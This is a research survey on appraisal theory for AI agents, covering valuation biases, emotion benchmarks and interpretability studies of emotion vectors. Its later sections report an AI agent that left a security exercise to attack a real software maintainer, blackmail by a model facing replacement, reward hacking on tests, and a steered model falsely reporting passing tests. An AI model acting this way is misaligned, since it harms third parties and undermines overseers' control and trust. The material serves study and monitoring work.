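A model can match people exactly and still value situations badly, as the Battleship results illustrate. In the formula that best fitted the players' sadness, intensity rises with roughly the third power of the chance of losing. Leaving aside a small constant, sadness at even odds is therefore only about 12 percent as strong as when defeat is certain. The formula for fear has a much larger constant, which the odds don't affect. The rest has an exponent of 1.21, so at even odds it is about 43 percent of what it would be if defeat were certain.

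Suppose the disk agent used these curves, without the constants, to weigh a 0.5 chance of losing 40 points against a benefit of 10 for meeting its deadline.

| How the agent weighs the loss | Weighted loss | Value of deleting the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20 | −10 |
| Fear curve | 17.3 | −7.3 |
| Sadness curve | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The agent that copies human sadness deletes the folder, and the other two leave it alone. Both curves come from formulas that fit people well, so a designer can't choose between them based on fit alone.

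People also misjudge how much control they have. A company's staff might believe its backups work 90 percent of the time when they work only half the time. If there is a 0.6 chance that another team needs the folder, and the harm from losing it is again 40, the staff would value deletion at 10 − 0.6 × 40 × 0.1 = 7.6. Its true value is 10 − 0.6 × 40 × 0.5 = −2, so a model that predicted the staff's appraisals perfectly would wrongly choose to delete the folder.

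People often judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, which can distort their ratings of blame. Suppose two agents follow the same careful procedure, but one loses files in a power cut. If people blame only that agent, a model trained on their ratings will learn to treat bad luck as carelessness.

A test of valuation therefore needs a different standard. Where outcomes can be measured, engineers can run the agent on copies of a real file system, with known owners and backups, and count the needed files it loses, the deadlines it misses and the unnecessary questions it asks. They need many runs, since a reckless deletion can turn out well by chance. But engineers can't tell from outcomes alone how many missed deadlines are as bad as one lost folder, or how serious it is to delete a worthless folder without permission.

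For such questions, the standard has to be human judgment made under better conditions than a quick rating. The judges should know all the relevant facts except how the case turned out, and they should have time to reconsider. They should rate control, responsibility and permission separately, so that engineers can see where the agent disagrees with the judges. Careful judges can still share a mistake, such as trusting the backups too much, so engineers should replace the judges' estimates with measured rates wherever they can.

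## Asking language models to appraise situations

Earlier systems need someone to turn a situation into a plan, a set of rules or a decision problem before they can appraise it, but a language model can start from ordinary text. Given a folder's edit history, a policy page and a message such as "please leave the March files alone until I'm back," it can judge whether the files matter to another team, whether anyone could restore them and whether deleting them would break a rule.

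Asking a language model to appraise situations saves designers a lot of work, but the model's judgments may be wrong, and even correct ones may have no effect on what the agent does.

### Reading appraisals from stories

To test the judgments themselves, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 true stories from people in Britain and the United States for *CAREBench*. Each person described a recent emotional event in about 95 words, with a chatbot helping to put the answers together. They also explained in their own words how much the event mattered, whether they had expected it, whether it helped or hurt them, how much control they had and who was responsible. Then they rated 22 statements on a five-point scale and reported their emotions. For 500 of the stories, five other people read only the story and answered as they thought the writer would.

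Six language models did the same task as these observers. The table shows the two largest models' errors, measured against the writers' own ratings.

| Statement | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 22 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| "This situation matters to me" | 0.217 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| "This situation is under my control" | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.352 |
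| "I am responsible for this situation" | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| "Someone else is responsible for this situation" | 0.402 | 0.393 | 0.451 |
| "This situation is fair and deserved" | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.348 |

Both models did better than the observers on average, but neither people nor models are good at working out how a particular writer appraised an event. If the errors are fractions of the scale's width, someone who always chose the middle option would have an error of about 0.35 on any statement whose ratings were evenly spread.

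Relevance looks like the easiest judgment, partly because nearly all the writers said that their event mattered. An agent at work has to find the few log entries and messages that matter when most don't, and a collection of emotional stories can't test that ability.

The models had the most trouble with control, certainty and responsibility. The disk agent needs to judge all three, but for some purposes it needs to judge the actual situation rather than how a person perceives it. CAREBench measures whether a model can tell how much control someone felt they had, an ability that would help the agent predict an owner's reaction. Testing the backup would be a better way for the agent to find out whether it can actually restore a folder.

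Sun and colleagues also checked whether explaining an appraisal first improves predictions. The models predicted ratings better when given the writer's own explanation, but most did worse when they wrote the explanation themselves. GPT-5.2's score for matching the writer's negative emotions fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's fell by about 0.06.

One possible reason is that the models exaggerate. A sports fan whose team had lost wrote that watching from home meant having no control over the game. Claude's version of the answer ended with feeling "completely powerless and frustrated." An agent that exaggerates risks like this before it acts could end up asking about every folder. But the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and both companies have since released newer models, so the effect may be smaller now.

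The models were also poor at predicting where people would disagree. The researchers asked four smaller models to rate the same story repeatedly and checked which of the 22 ratings varied most. For one of the four, Qwen 3.5, the rating that varied most was also the one human observers disagreed on most in 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for picking at random. So if an agent gives the same answer every time it is asked whether a deletion is acceptable, that is not evidence that the people affected would agree.

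### Changing an appraisal to see what follows

A model could predict emotions well without using appraisals, for example by learning that stories about missed flights usually involve anger. To check for this, Sun and colleagues looked for cases in which a writer and an observer rated the same appraisal on opposite sides of the scale. They gave the model the story with the writer's explanation, then with the observer's, and recorded how its predictions changed.

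If a writer blames herself for missing a flight but an observer blames the airline, the observer may expect her to feel angry, though she reported guilt. A model passes the test to the extent that its predictions shift in the same direction, and shift more when the two people differ more.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 tracked the human differences moderately or strongly on most appraisals. Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM, a model trained on counseling dialogues, tracked them more weakly, and EmoLLaMA, a model trained on emotion data, hardly responded. Predictions of how good or bad the writer felt were most sensitive to conduciveness, as appraisal theory suggests. Yet Llama and PsyLLM had identified negative emotions slightly better than the human observers, so accurate emotion labels are weak evidence that a model has captured the appraisals behind them.

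The swap changes more than one judgment, though, because two people's explanations also differ in tone and detail, and either may name an emotion outright. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove causal reasoning. A stricter version would change one sentence about control and nothing else.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, wrote their own stories, which gave them more control over how the stories differed. They used three settings in which each side can cooperate or defect: the split-or-steal game that Houlihan and colleagues studied, a business deal and a relationship. Four outcomes, three versions of fairness and four of responsibility make 48 combinations. They wrote each combination in three wordings for each setting, for a total of 432 stories.

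Four models chose the main character's emotion from a list of six. Their choices matched appraisal theory in 52 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for guessing. No human participants answered the questions, so some of the "wrong" answers may be ones that many people would give.

The models' ratings of each emotion depended on the outcome and on fairness, but hardly on who was responsible. Gemma 7B predicted strong anger whenever a story called the result unfair, regardless of the outcome. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut from unfairness to anger. That is plausible, but combining every outcome with every description also produces some strange stories, and it isn't obvious what someone should feel after taking all the money and then judging the result unfair.

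Another 150 prompts reversed the task, giving only the character's emotion and asking the models to infer what had happened and how the character judged it. The models linked anger, disappointment and regret mainly to being betrayed after cooperating. They rarely inferred that both sides had defected, even though that outcome is just as bad for the character. They correctly linked joy to helpful outcomes and anger to harmful ones, but they didn't reliably connect emotions with responsibility.

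An agent needs this kind of backward reasoning when it receives an angry message. If it can't tell anger at something it did from disappointment about bad luck, it may apologize for a disk failure or miss a complaint about something it deleted. But the four models are old, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than human observers on CAREBench's ratings of responsibility, so current models may have less trouble with this.

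### Agents that appraise before they reply

*An Appraisal-Based Chain-Of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (Croissant, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design in which a game character has a memory containing its personality and situation. Each time the player says something, a language model first writes what the character now feels and adds this to the memory. It then uses the whole memory to write the character's reply, so earlier emotions can influence later dialogue.

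Croissant and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 42 questions about what someone would feel in a short scenario. The model answered 24 correctly when it saw each question separately, 31 when it could also see its earlier answers, and 35 when it also appraised each situation before answering. Memory therefore accounted for seven of the eleven additional correct answers, and appraisal for the other four. They also report that, in a game, the version with both memory and appraisal did better than simpler versions on several measures of user experience.

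*CPM-MultiAgent*, the patient simulator, builds in much more of Scherer's theory. Nursing students practice conversations with it, and it goes through these steps each time the student speaks:

1. A trigger analyzer identifies what has just happened and relates it to the patient's concerns, goals and history. Its instructions forbid it to name an emotion.
2. Four appraisal agents carry out Scherer's checks in order: relevance, implications, coping potential and norms. Each one reads the results of those before it.
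3. Each of the four reviews the others' results and keeps, qualifies or revises its own.
4. An integration agent raises or lowers each of ten emotions by one point on a five-point scale, or leaves it unchanged.
5. A critic checks the update and can send it back for revision. Once the critic approves it or the limit on revisions runs out, the system writes the patient's reply.

The agents are all the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with different instructions. The peer review relaxes Scherer's fixed order, because a later check can lead an earlier one to change its result.

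In one example from the prompts for the comparison systems, a man is worried about a scan and wants to understand it before he consents. The nurse tells him to sign, refuses to explain and accuses him of wasting time. The researchers want the update to lower his satisfaction and raise his anger and nervousness. His fear should stay the same, because the nurse has given him no evidence of a new medical danger.

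The one-point limit prevents abrupt changes in the patient's mood, but it discards most information about how serious an event is. A slightly rude remark and a terrible diagnosis can each raise an emotion by only one point. That may be acceptable over a long conversation, but an agent with one chance to decide whether to delete a folder needs an estimate of how bad the loss would be.

### What the appraisal steps improve

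Twelve nursing experts rated the overall quality of the system's output on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.22 for 39 conversations with students and 4.23 for 120 cases with a single remark by a nurse. Four language models acting as judges rated the conversations lower, with averages from 2.85 to 3.41. Their averages for the single remarks ranged from 3.74 to 4.79.

The experts also compared CPM-MultiAgent with simpler methods. They found its emotional changes more plausible than those of a direct prompt in 37 of 50 cases, less plausible in 6 and equally plausible in 7. Compared with Self-Refine, in which one model criticizes and revises its own answer, they found CPM-MultiAgent's changes more plausible in 31 cases, less plausible in 10 and equally plausible in 9.

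The language-model judges scored CPM-MultiAgent closer to the better alternatives. The closest was self-consistency, which takes the most common of five answers from a model. CPM-MultiAgent scored 0.07 to 0.20 points higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for two of the four judges. If each role takes one call to the language model, CPM-MultiAgent makes at least 11 calls before the patient replies. Some of its advantage could come from the extra calls rather than from the theory.

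The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table shows how far the average rating fell across the four judges.

| Component removed | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|
| Trigger analysis | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Relevance check | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Implications check | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Coping check | 0.11 to 0.34 |
| Norm check | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Peer review | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Critic | 0.08 to 0.33 |

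Every judge's rating fell least when the norm check was missing, but this does not show that norms matter least. The norm agent comes last, so none of the other first-round appraisals depend on it, whereas removing the relevance check also leaves the three later agents without its result. A fairer comparison would replace each check with an irrelevant question of similar length, to keep the number of steps the same.

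In the detailed ratings, some components improved the explanation more than the behavior. Without the implications check, all four judges rated the system's explanation of the patient's emotions significantly lower, but only one rated the patient's expression of them significantly lower. Better explanations may be useful in themselves in a training tool, but they are worth much less in an agent that handles files if it still deletes the same ones.

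Neither of these systems has to choose between actions with real consequences, so their results are evidence about believable characters. A game character can appraise a threat convincingly and still plan badly. *CPM-MultiAgent* mentions some work closer to decision-making, such as EvoEmo, which evolves emotional strategies for agents that negotiate prices. A negotiator's success can be measured, but showing anger to get a discount is different from using an appraisal to decide what matters. Ferreira's design for assistants, which is untested, does use a check like Scherer's to decide when to act.

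Researchers could test whether appraisals improve decisions by giving two versions of the disk agent the same files, tools and number of model calls. One would go through the four appraisals, and the other would use its extra calls to reconsider its plan without a prescribed method. The appraisals would be worth having if the first agent made better decisions overall.

### When a stated judgment doesn't prevent the act

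An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can recognize harm when asked about it and still cause it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

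*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers.

When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that the attack would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said this would harm real people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

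There are at least three possible explanations. The first is that the model misjudges the situation while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. This resembles wishful thinking in EMA, because the mistaken belief removes an obstacle to the goal.

Or the model may judge the harm correctly but give it too little weight. Anthropic's review of a set of cybersecurity incidents suggests that both faults occur. Anthropic found that Claude reasoned in a biased way, disregarding or misreading evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it pursued a narrow task recklessly.

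The third possibility is that the agent makes the judgment only because it is asked. The exercise directs its attention to the protected data, so it may never consider the harm to the victim unless someone asks "would this harm anyone?" Similarly, EMA can leave the frame for a threat inactive.

Telling the model that the target was real should have reduced the attacks if the only problem was missing information. But the model may not have believed the notice, which was false in the replays. This makes the replays hard to interpret, although the original incident involved real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

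The test for wishful thinking could separate the first two explanations. Researchers would interrupt the model during the task and ask how likely the target is to be real, varying only whether reaching the goal requires an attack. If the estimate stays high and the model attacks anyway, the harm has too little weight in its choice.

### Editing the appraisal

A more general test is to change what an agent has written in its appraisal and see whether it acts differently. Suppose the disk agent reads a backup log, writes whether it could restore a folder, and then decides whether to delete that folder. Before the agent decides, researchers sometimes replace "I can restore this folder" with "I can't restore this folder," or the reverse. They also vary the log, so that every combination of log and statement occurs.

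The table gives invented results for two agents, as the share of runs in which each one deletes the folder.

| Agent and log | Appraisal says it can restore the folder | Appraisal says it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, log shows a backup | 90% | 25% |
| Agent A, log shows no backup | 75% | 10% |
| Agent B, log shows a backup | 90% | 85% |
| Agent B, log shows no backup | 15% | 10% |

When the appraisal matches the log, both agents delete the folder 90 percent of the time if there is a backup and 10 percent of the time if there isn't, so ordinary testing would not distinguish them. Editing the appraisal changes Agent A's deletion rate by 65 percentage points but Agent B's by only 5. Agent A acts on its appraisal, while Agent B acts mostly on the log and writes an appraisal that happens to agree.

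Agent B isn't necessarily the worse design. When there is no backup but the appraisal lists one, Agent A deletes the folder in 75 percent of runs and Agent B in 15 percent. If the appraisal controls the choice, an engineer can correct the agent by correcting the appraisal, but every error in the appraisal also carries over to the action. The best agent would notice that the appraisal contradicts the log and check again for a backup.

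An agent that deleted the folder 90 percent of the time in all four conditions would be more worrying, because neither the facts nor its own judgment would affect what it did. The replays of the AISI incident come closer to this pattern, at least in how the agent responded to the fact that the target was a real person.

The test needs controls because an agent might react to any unexpected text. Researchers should also reword the appraisal without changing its meaning and edit a detail that shouldn't matter. They should put the same sentence in a note from a colleague to see whether the agent treats its own appraisal differently. Each appraisal needs a separate edit, since an agent might respond to a change in control but ignore a change in permission. In CPM-MultiAgent, for example, researchers could switch the norm check from "violated" to "aligned" and see whether the patient becomes less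 angry. The study removed the whole check, which shows whether having it improves the ratings, but not whether its result determines the emotion.

Editing text also can't reach a judgment that the model never writes down, which would require changes to its internal activity.

Designers can also build the link between appraisal and action into the surrounding program, which could, for example, block the delete command whenever the appraisal rates the agent as lacking permission. But an agent that writes its own appraisal could get past this by writing a favorable one, much as Mythos 5 produced invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. A separate model with no deadline to meet would be a safer judge of the proposed action. Since Mythos 5 often recognized the harm when asked directly, such a check might have stopped some of its attacks. The second model should read the logs and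 permissions itself, because a summary from the first could leave out the edit history.

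## Appraisals and emotions represented inside language models

A language model may represent an appraisal of a situation without including it in its output. Researchers look for these appraisals in the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text.

### How probes and steering work

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. By the later layers, the list for one token also contains information about the text before it.

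A probe estimates a single concept from such a list. To build one for control, engineers could collect descriptions of situations that people have rated for control, record the model's internal activity *x* as it reads each one, and fit this equation:

r = v · x + b

Here *r* is the estimated rating, *v* contains a weight for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in *x* by its weight and adding the results. Suppose *x* has only two numbers, (2, 1), the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and *b* is 1. The estimate is 1.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.

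The weights also define a direction, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activity while the model runs. Adding 1.5 times the weights changes the activity to (2.9, 2.2) and raises the estimate to 4.5. The model continues from the altered activity, and the researchers check whether its answer changes.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing that activity changes the output. However, a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the result with random pushes of the same size.

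### Isolating one appraisal

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for appraisals in this way, using 6,800 accounts of real events. The writers had named the emotion they felt and rated each event on 23 appraisal variables. One writer reported fear when a housemate attacked with a knife, and rated the event as very unpleasant and entirely someone else's doing.

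Ten models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters chose one of 13 emotions for each account. They matched the writer's own choice at least about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for human readers and 7 percent for guessing. Tak and colleagues then analyzed only the accounts that each model had labeled correctly. Their analysis helps show how a model reaches a right answer, but an engineer investigating a failure needs to know whether the probes work when the model is wrong.

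In all ten models, probes for emotion became more accurate up to the middle layers and improved little after that. In Llama 3.2 1B, their accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 16. Copying a model's internal activity from one story into its processing of another could transfer the first story's emotion. When the activity was copied from the components that gather information from earlier words, this worked only in the middle layers.

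Separating one appraisal from the others is harder, because appraisals tend to occur together. People often rate events caused by someone else as unpleasant, so a direction for "other-agency", meaning that someone else caused the event, may also contain unpleasantness. Tak and colleagues removed the overlap with this formula:

zₐ = (I − P₋ₐ) vₐ

The vector vₐ is the probe direction for appraisal *a*. P₋ₐ picks out the part of it that the other appraisal directions can reproduce, and *I* leaves a vector unchanged, so zₐ is what remains after subtracting that part. The researchers scaled zₐ to a length of 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength β and added it to the model's activity:

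x ← x + β zₐ / ‖zₐ‖

For example, if the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the direction for other-agency is (−0.6, 0.8), adding the other-agency direction lowers the pleasantness reading by 0.6. Removing its overlap with the pleasantness direction leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling. Adding (0, 1) raises the other-agency reading by 0.8 and leaves the pleasantness reading unchanged.

When Tak and colleagues added the isolated other-agency direction at layer 9, the model chose anger more often, and subtracting it led to more guilt. Increasing pleasantness led to more joy and pride, but increasing it while reducing other-agency produced pride and no joy. These changes mostly fit appraisal theory, although less other-agency doesn't have to mean guilt, since sadness would make more sense for a loss that nobody caused.

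The evidence for these effects comes only from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten models. The steering changed which emotion the model attributed to a writer, and the model made no decisions of its own. Tak and colleagues also acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions inside the model. Their formula removes other appraisals, but not emotions, from a direction, so the other-agency direction could still contain some anger. If it does, adding it would produce more anger without changing the model's judgment of who was responsible.

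### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did examine its choices. They looked for emotions rather than appraisals, using a list of 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They extracted a direction, or emotion vector, for each word as follows:

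1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all.
2. The researchers recorded the model's activity as it processed each story, starting at the 50th token, and averaged it for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

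The researchers also tested whether the vectors respond to meaning rather than to words that may be more common in stories about an emotion, such as "dark" and "scream" in stories about fear. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers change only the dose. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose becomes life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

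Another version varies the danger while keeping the user equally cheerful. The user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. A related vector, "terrified", is more active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000. The difference becomes clear only in later layers, once the model has combined the number with its context. This is good evidence that the model judges danger in context, but it doesn't show whether the model represents how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, or how little anyone could do about it.

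### From emotion vectors to preferences

To study how the vectors relate to valuation, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities and recorded which it preferred. They presented every pair from a set of 64 activities in both orders, making 4,032 comparisons, and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

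The researchers then measured how strongly each emotion vector activated while Claude read about an activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated with them at −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, they steered the model as it read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 percent of comparisons, and a 303-point deficit means winning about 15 percent. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

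So the vectors can change how much the model favors an option, but the experiment doesn't show why. Adding the "hostile" vector while Claude reads "format data into tables" might make the activity itself seem hostile, in which case rejecting it would be a reasonable response to a changed appraisal. Or the vector might lower the score without changing the appraisal. The choices were also hypothetical, since Claude didn't have to carry out the activity it picked.

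### Blackmail and cheating

Two other experiments tested more consequential behavior. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Jeong (2026) notes in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72 percent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

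Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so removing a negative emotion doesn't always make a model safer, perhaps because nervousness is partly a response to risk.

The second experiment used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test cases, and fell when the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

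When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model's text contained capital letters and outbursts as it cheated. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no visible signs of distress. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning, and cautions that training a model not to express emotions could teach it to hide them.

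Emotion probes also appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. *Emotion Probes*, a set of notes on that document, reports that readings taken during 450 questions about the model's own circumstances were less negative than those of earlier models. The companion notes, *Model Welfare*, add that representations of negative affect preceded reward hacking. Other developers have begun to use such readings to control agents directly. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) describes a system that uses them to choose which stored skill an agent should apply.

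### Replications in open models

In Claude, the largest difference among the emotion vectors corresponded to how pleasant people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.81. Several groups have looked for similar structure in models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations with pleasantness of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The match with arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

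The pattern also appeared at different depths. Apertus showed it only in the second half of its layers, while in Gemma it peaked early and then faded. A probe position that works in one model therefore may not work in another. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found a similar arrangement of emotions in three more models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The arrangement was slightly curved, so straight directions capture most of it but not all.

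This geometry is unsurprising in systems trained on human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that even a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal something similar. Evidence about behavior is more informative but scarcer.

Jeong steered nine small models and used a separate program to classify the emotion in their text. The emotion changed as intended in 37 of 40 cases, although stronger steering made some models repeat themselves or produce nonsense. This shows that steering can control the tone of the writing, but doesn't show that it can control decisions.

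*Gemotions*, an informal replication in Gemma4-31B, repeated the blackmail scenario. The model blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs without steering, 89 percent when steered toward "desperate" and 82 percent when steered toward "calm". The changes are in the expected direction but small. Reliably detecting a rise from 86 to 89 percent would take about 1,900 runs per condition.

A single vector may not represent a single emotion. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that broad categories, such as positive and negative, organize the models' activity more strongly than specific emotions do, although probes can still recover the specific ones. A high reading on a "desperate" vector may therefore mostly mean that something is going badly.

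A brief spike in an emotion vector's activity can also mislead, so a monitor should not raise an alarm over one token. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that 51.5 percent of emotion vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content, such as bare numbers. The figure for random directions was 66 percent, so the emotion vectors peaked on meaningful words more often than chance.

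### A direction for tasks that are going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring an appraisal in a working agent. They looked for a direction they call task badness, which resembles a judgment of low conduciveness. They had three open models write stories in which one of 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup, went well or badly. They told the models not to state how the task was going or use emotional words, and none of the stories involved cheating. The direction is the difference between a model's average activity for the two kinds of story.

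The researchers first checked what the direction responds to by showing the models a message that gave the number of times a fix had failed and the number of seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, leveling off after about ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to change them. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of its internal activity. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the same period. A randomly chosen cheating run has a 77 percent chance of showing a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest run.

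The absolute level was much less useful, because 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. Task badness fell to 0.8 percent after a run cheated, but stayed at 5.6 percent in the runs that kept failing honestly.

Steering provides the causal evidence. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on one task when the researchers subtracted different directions from its activations, using the same amount for each.

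| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task with progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, situation part only | 70% |
| Task badness, mood part only | 33% |

A random direction left the rate unchanged. The nostalgia direction lowered it somewhat, although nostalgia has nothing to do with programming, so part of the effect may not be specific to failure. But the task badness direction had a much larger effect. On another task, adding it raised cheating from 41 to 87 percent.

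The last two rows separate emotion from situation. The mood part is the portion of the task badness direction that a combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce, and the situation part is the remainder. Subtracting the mood part did far more to prevent cheating, but this doesn't show that a feeling-like state matters more than the judgment behind it, because the method assigns everything the two have in common to mood. Stories about desperate people are often about people whose efforts keep failing, so a "desperate" direction probably includes information about blocked goals. As warning signs, the two parts performed about equally well, with scores of 80 percent for mood and 75 percent for situation, compared with 77 percent for the whole direction.

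With moderate steering, Qwen still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Doubling the steering strength stopped the cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed just after receiving a message that they had failed. Like wishful thinking in EMA, this removed the pressure by distorting the agent's view of the situation. An engineer who looked only at the cheating rate would have chosen this steering strength.

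The pattern varied across models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4 percent on one benchmark, but the level of task badness didn't distinguish runs that would cheat from runs that would fail honestly. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the cheating rate on the contradictory programming tasks. It had no effect on a business assignment where the model could copy a competitor's work and the instructions were unclear about whether this was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness affects cheating only when the model recognizes it as cheating. A probe for norm compatibility could test this explanation.

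The steering doses that had an effect were also about ten times larger than the rise that occurs naturally before cheating, so ordinary variation in task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to calling such findings "functional emotions", the term Anthropic's researchers use. They argue that emotions have two main functions, interpreting situations in context and reorganizing how a person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of the first function in Claude and little of the second. In their view, the vectors represent concepts of emotions.

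Part of their case is that brain studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each emotion. They therefore think a fixed "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than a flexible emotional process. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses appraisals to compare models with people and also finds the models' emotion concepts too rigid. But some of the consistency in Claude's vectors comes from the method, since averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion hides differences between the stories. The rest of the model's activity can also vary a great deal even if the vector is the same every time.

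Their point about lasting change fits one of Sofroniew and colleagues' findings. The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors reflect that character's emotions, and may go back to reflecting those of Claude's own role when the story ends. The researchers found no emotional state of Claude's that stayed continuously active. But they point out that a language model can look back at its earlier activity, so it could keep track of a state without keeping it active.

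Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this possibility in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had each model "visit" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and write a few sentences about every visit. They then had the model process the finished text again, and added a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. They turned off this steering before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored results of earlier processing differed.

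In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and more negative steering made it less likely. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid. A temporary change can therefore affect a later decision without leaving a sign in the text. If something similar happened while the disk agent read about a folder, an engineer could read the entire transcript without learning why the agent later avoided that folder.

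The same study shows why this isn't quite an emotion in the agent. In the three models tested on this point, steering had about the same effect when the text described visits by someone named Maya. It also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone. The models seem to have stored a value for the place rather than a memory of how they felt there. That would be a weak kind of emotion, but it is close to what an appraisal model requires, a value attached to an object.

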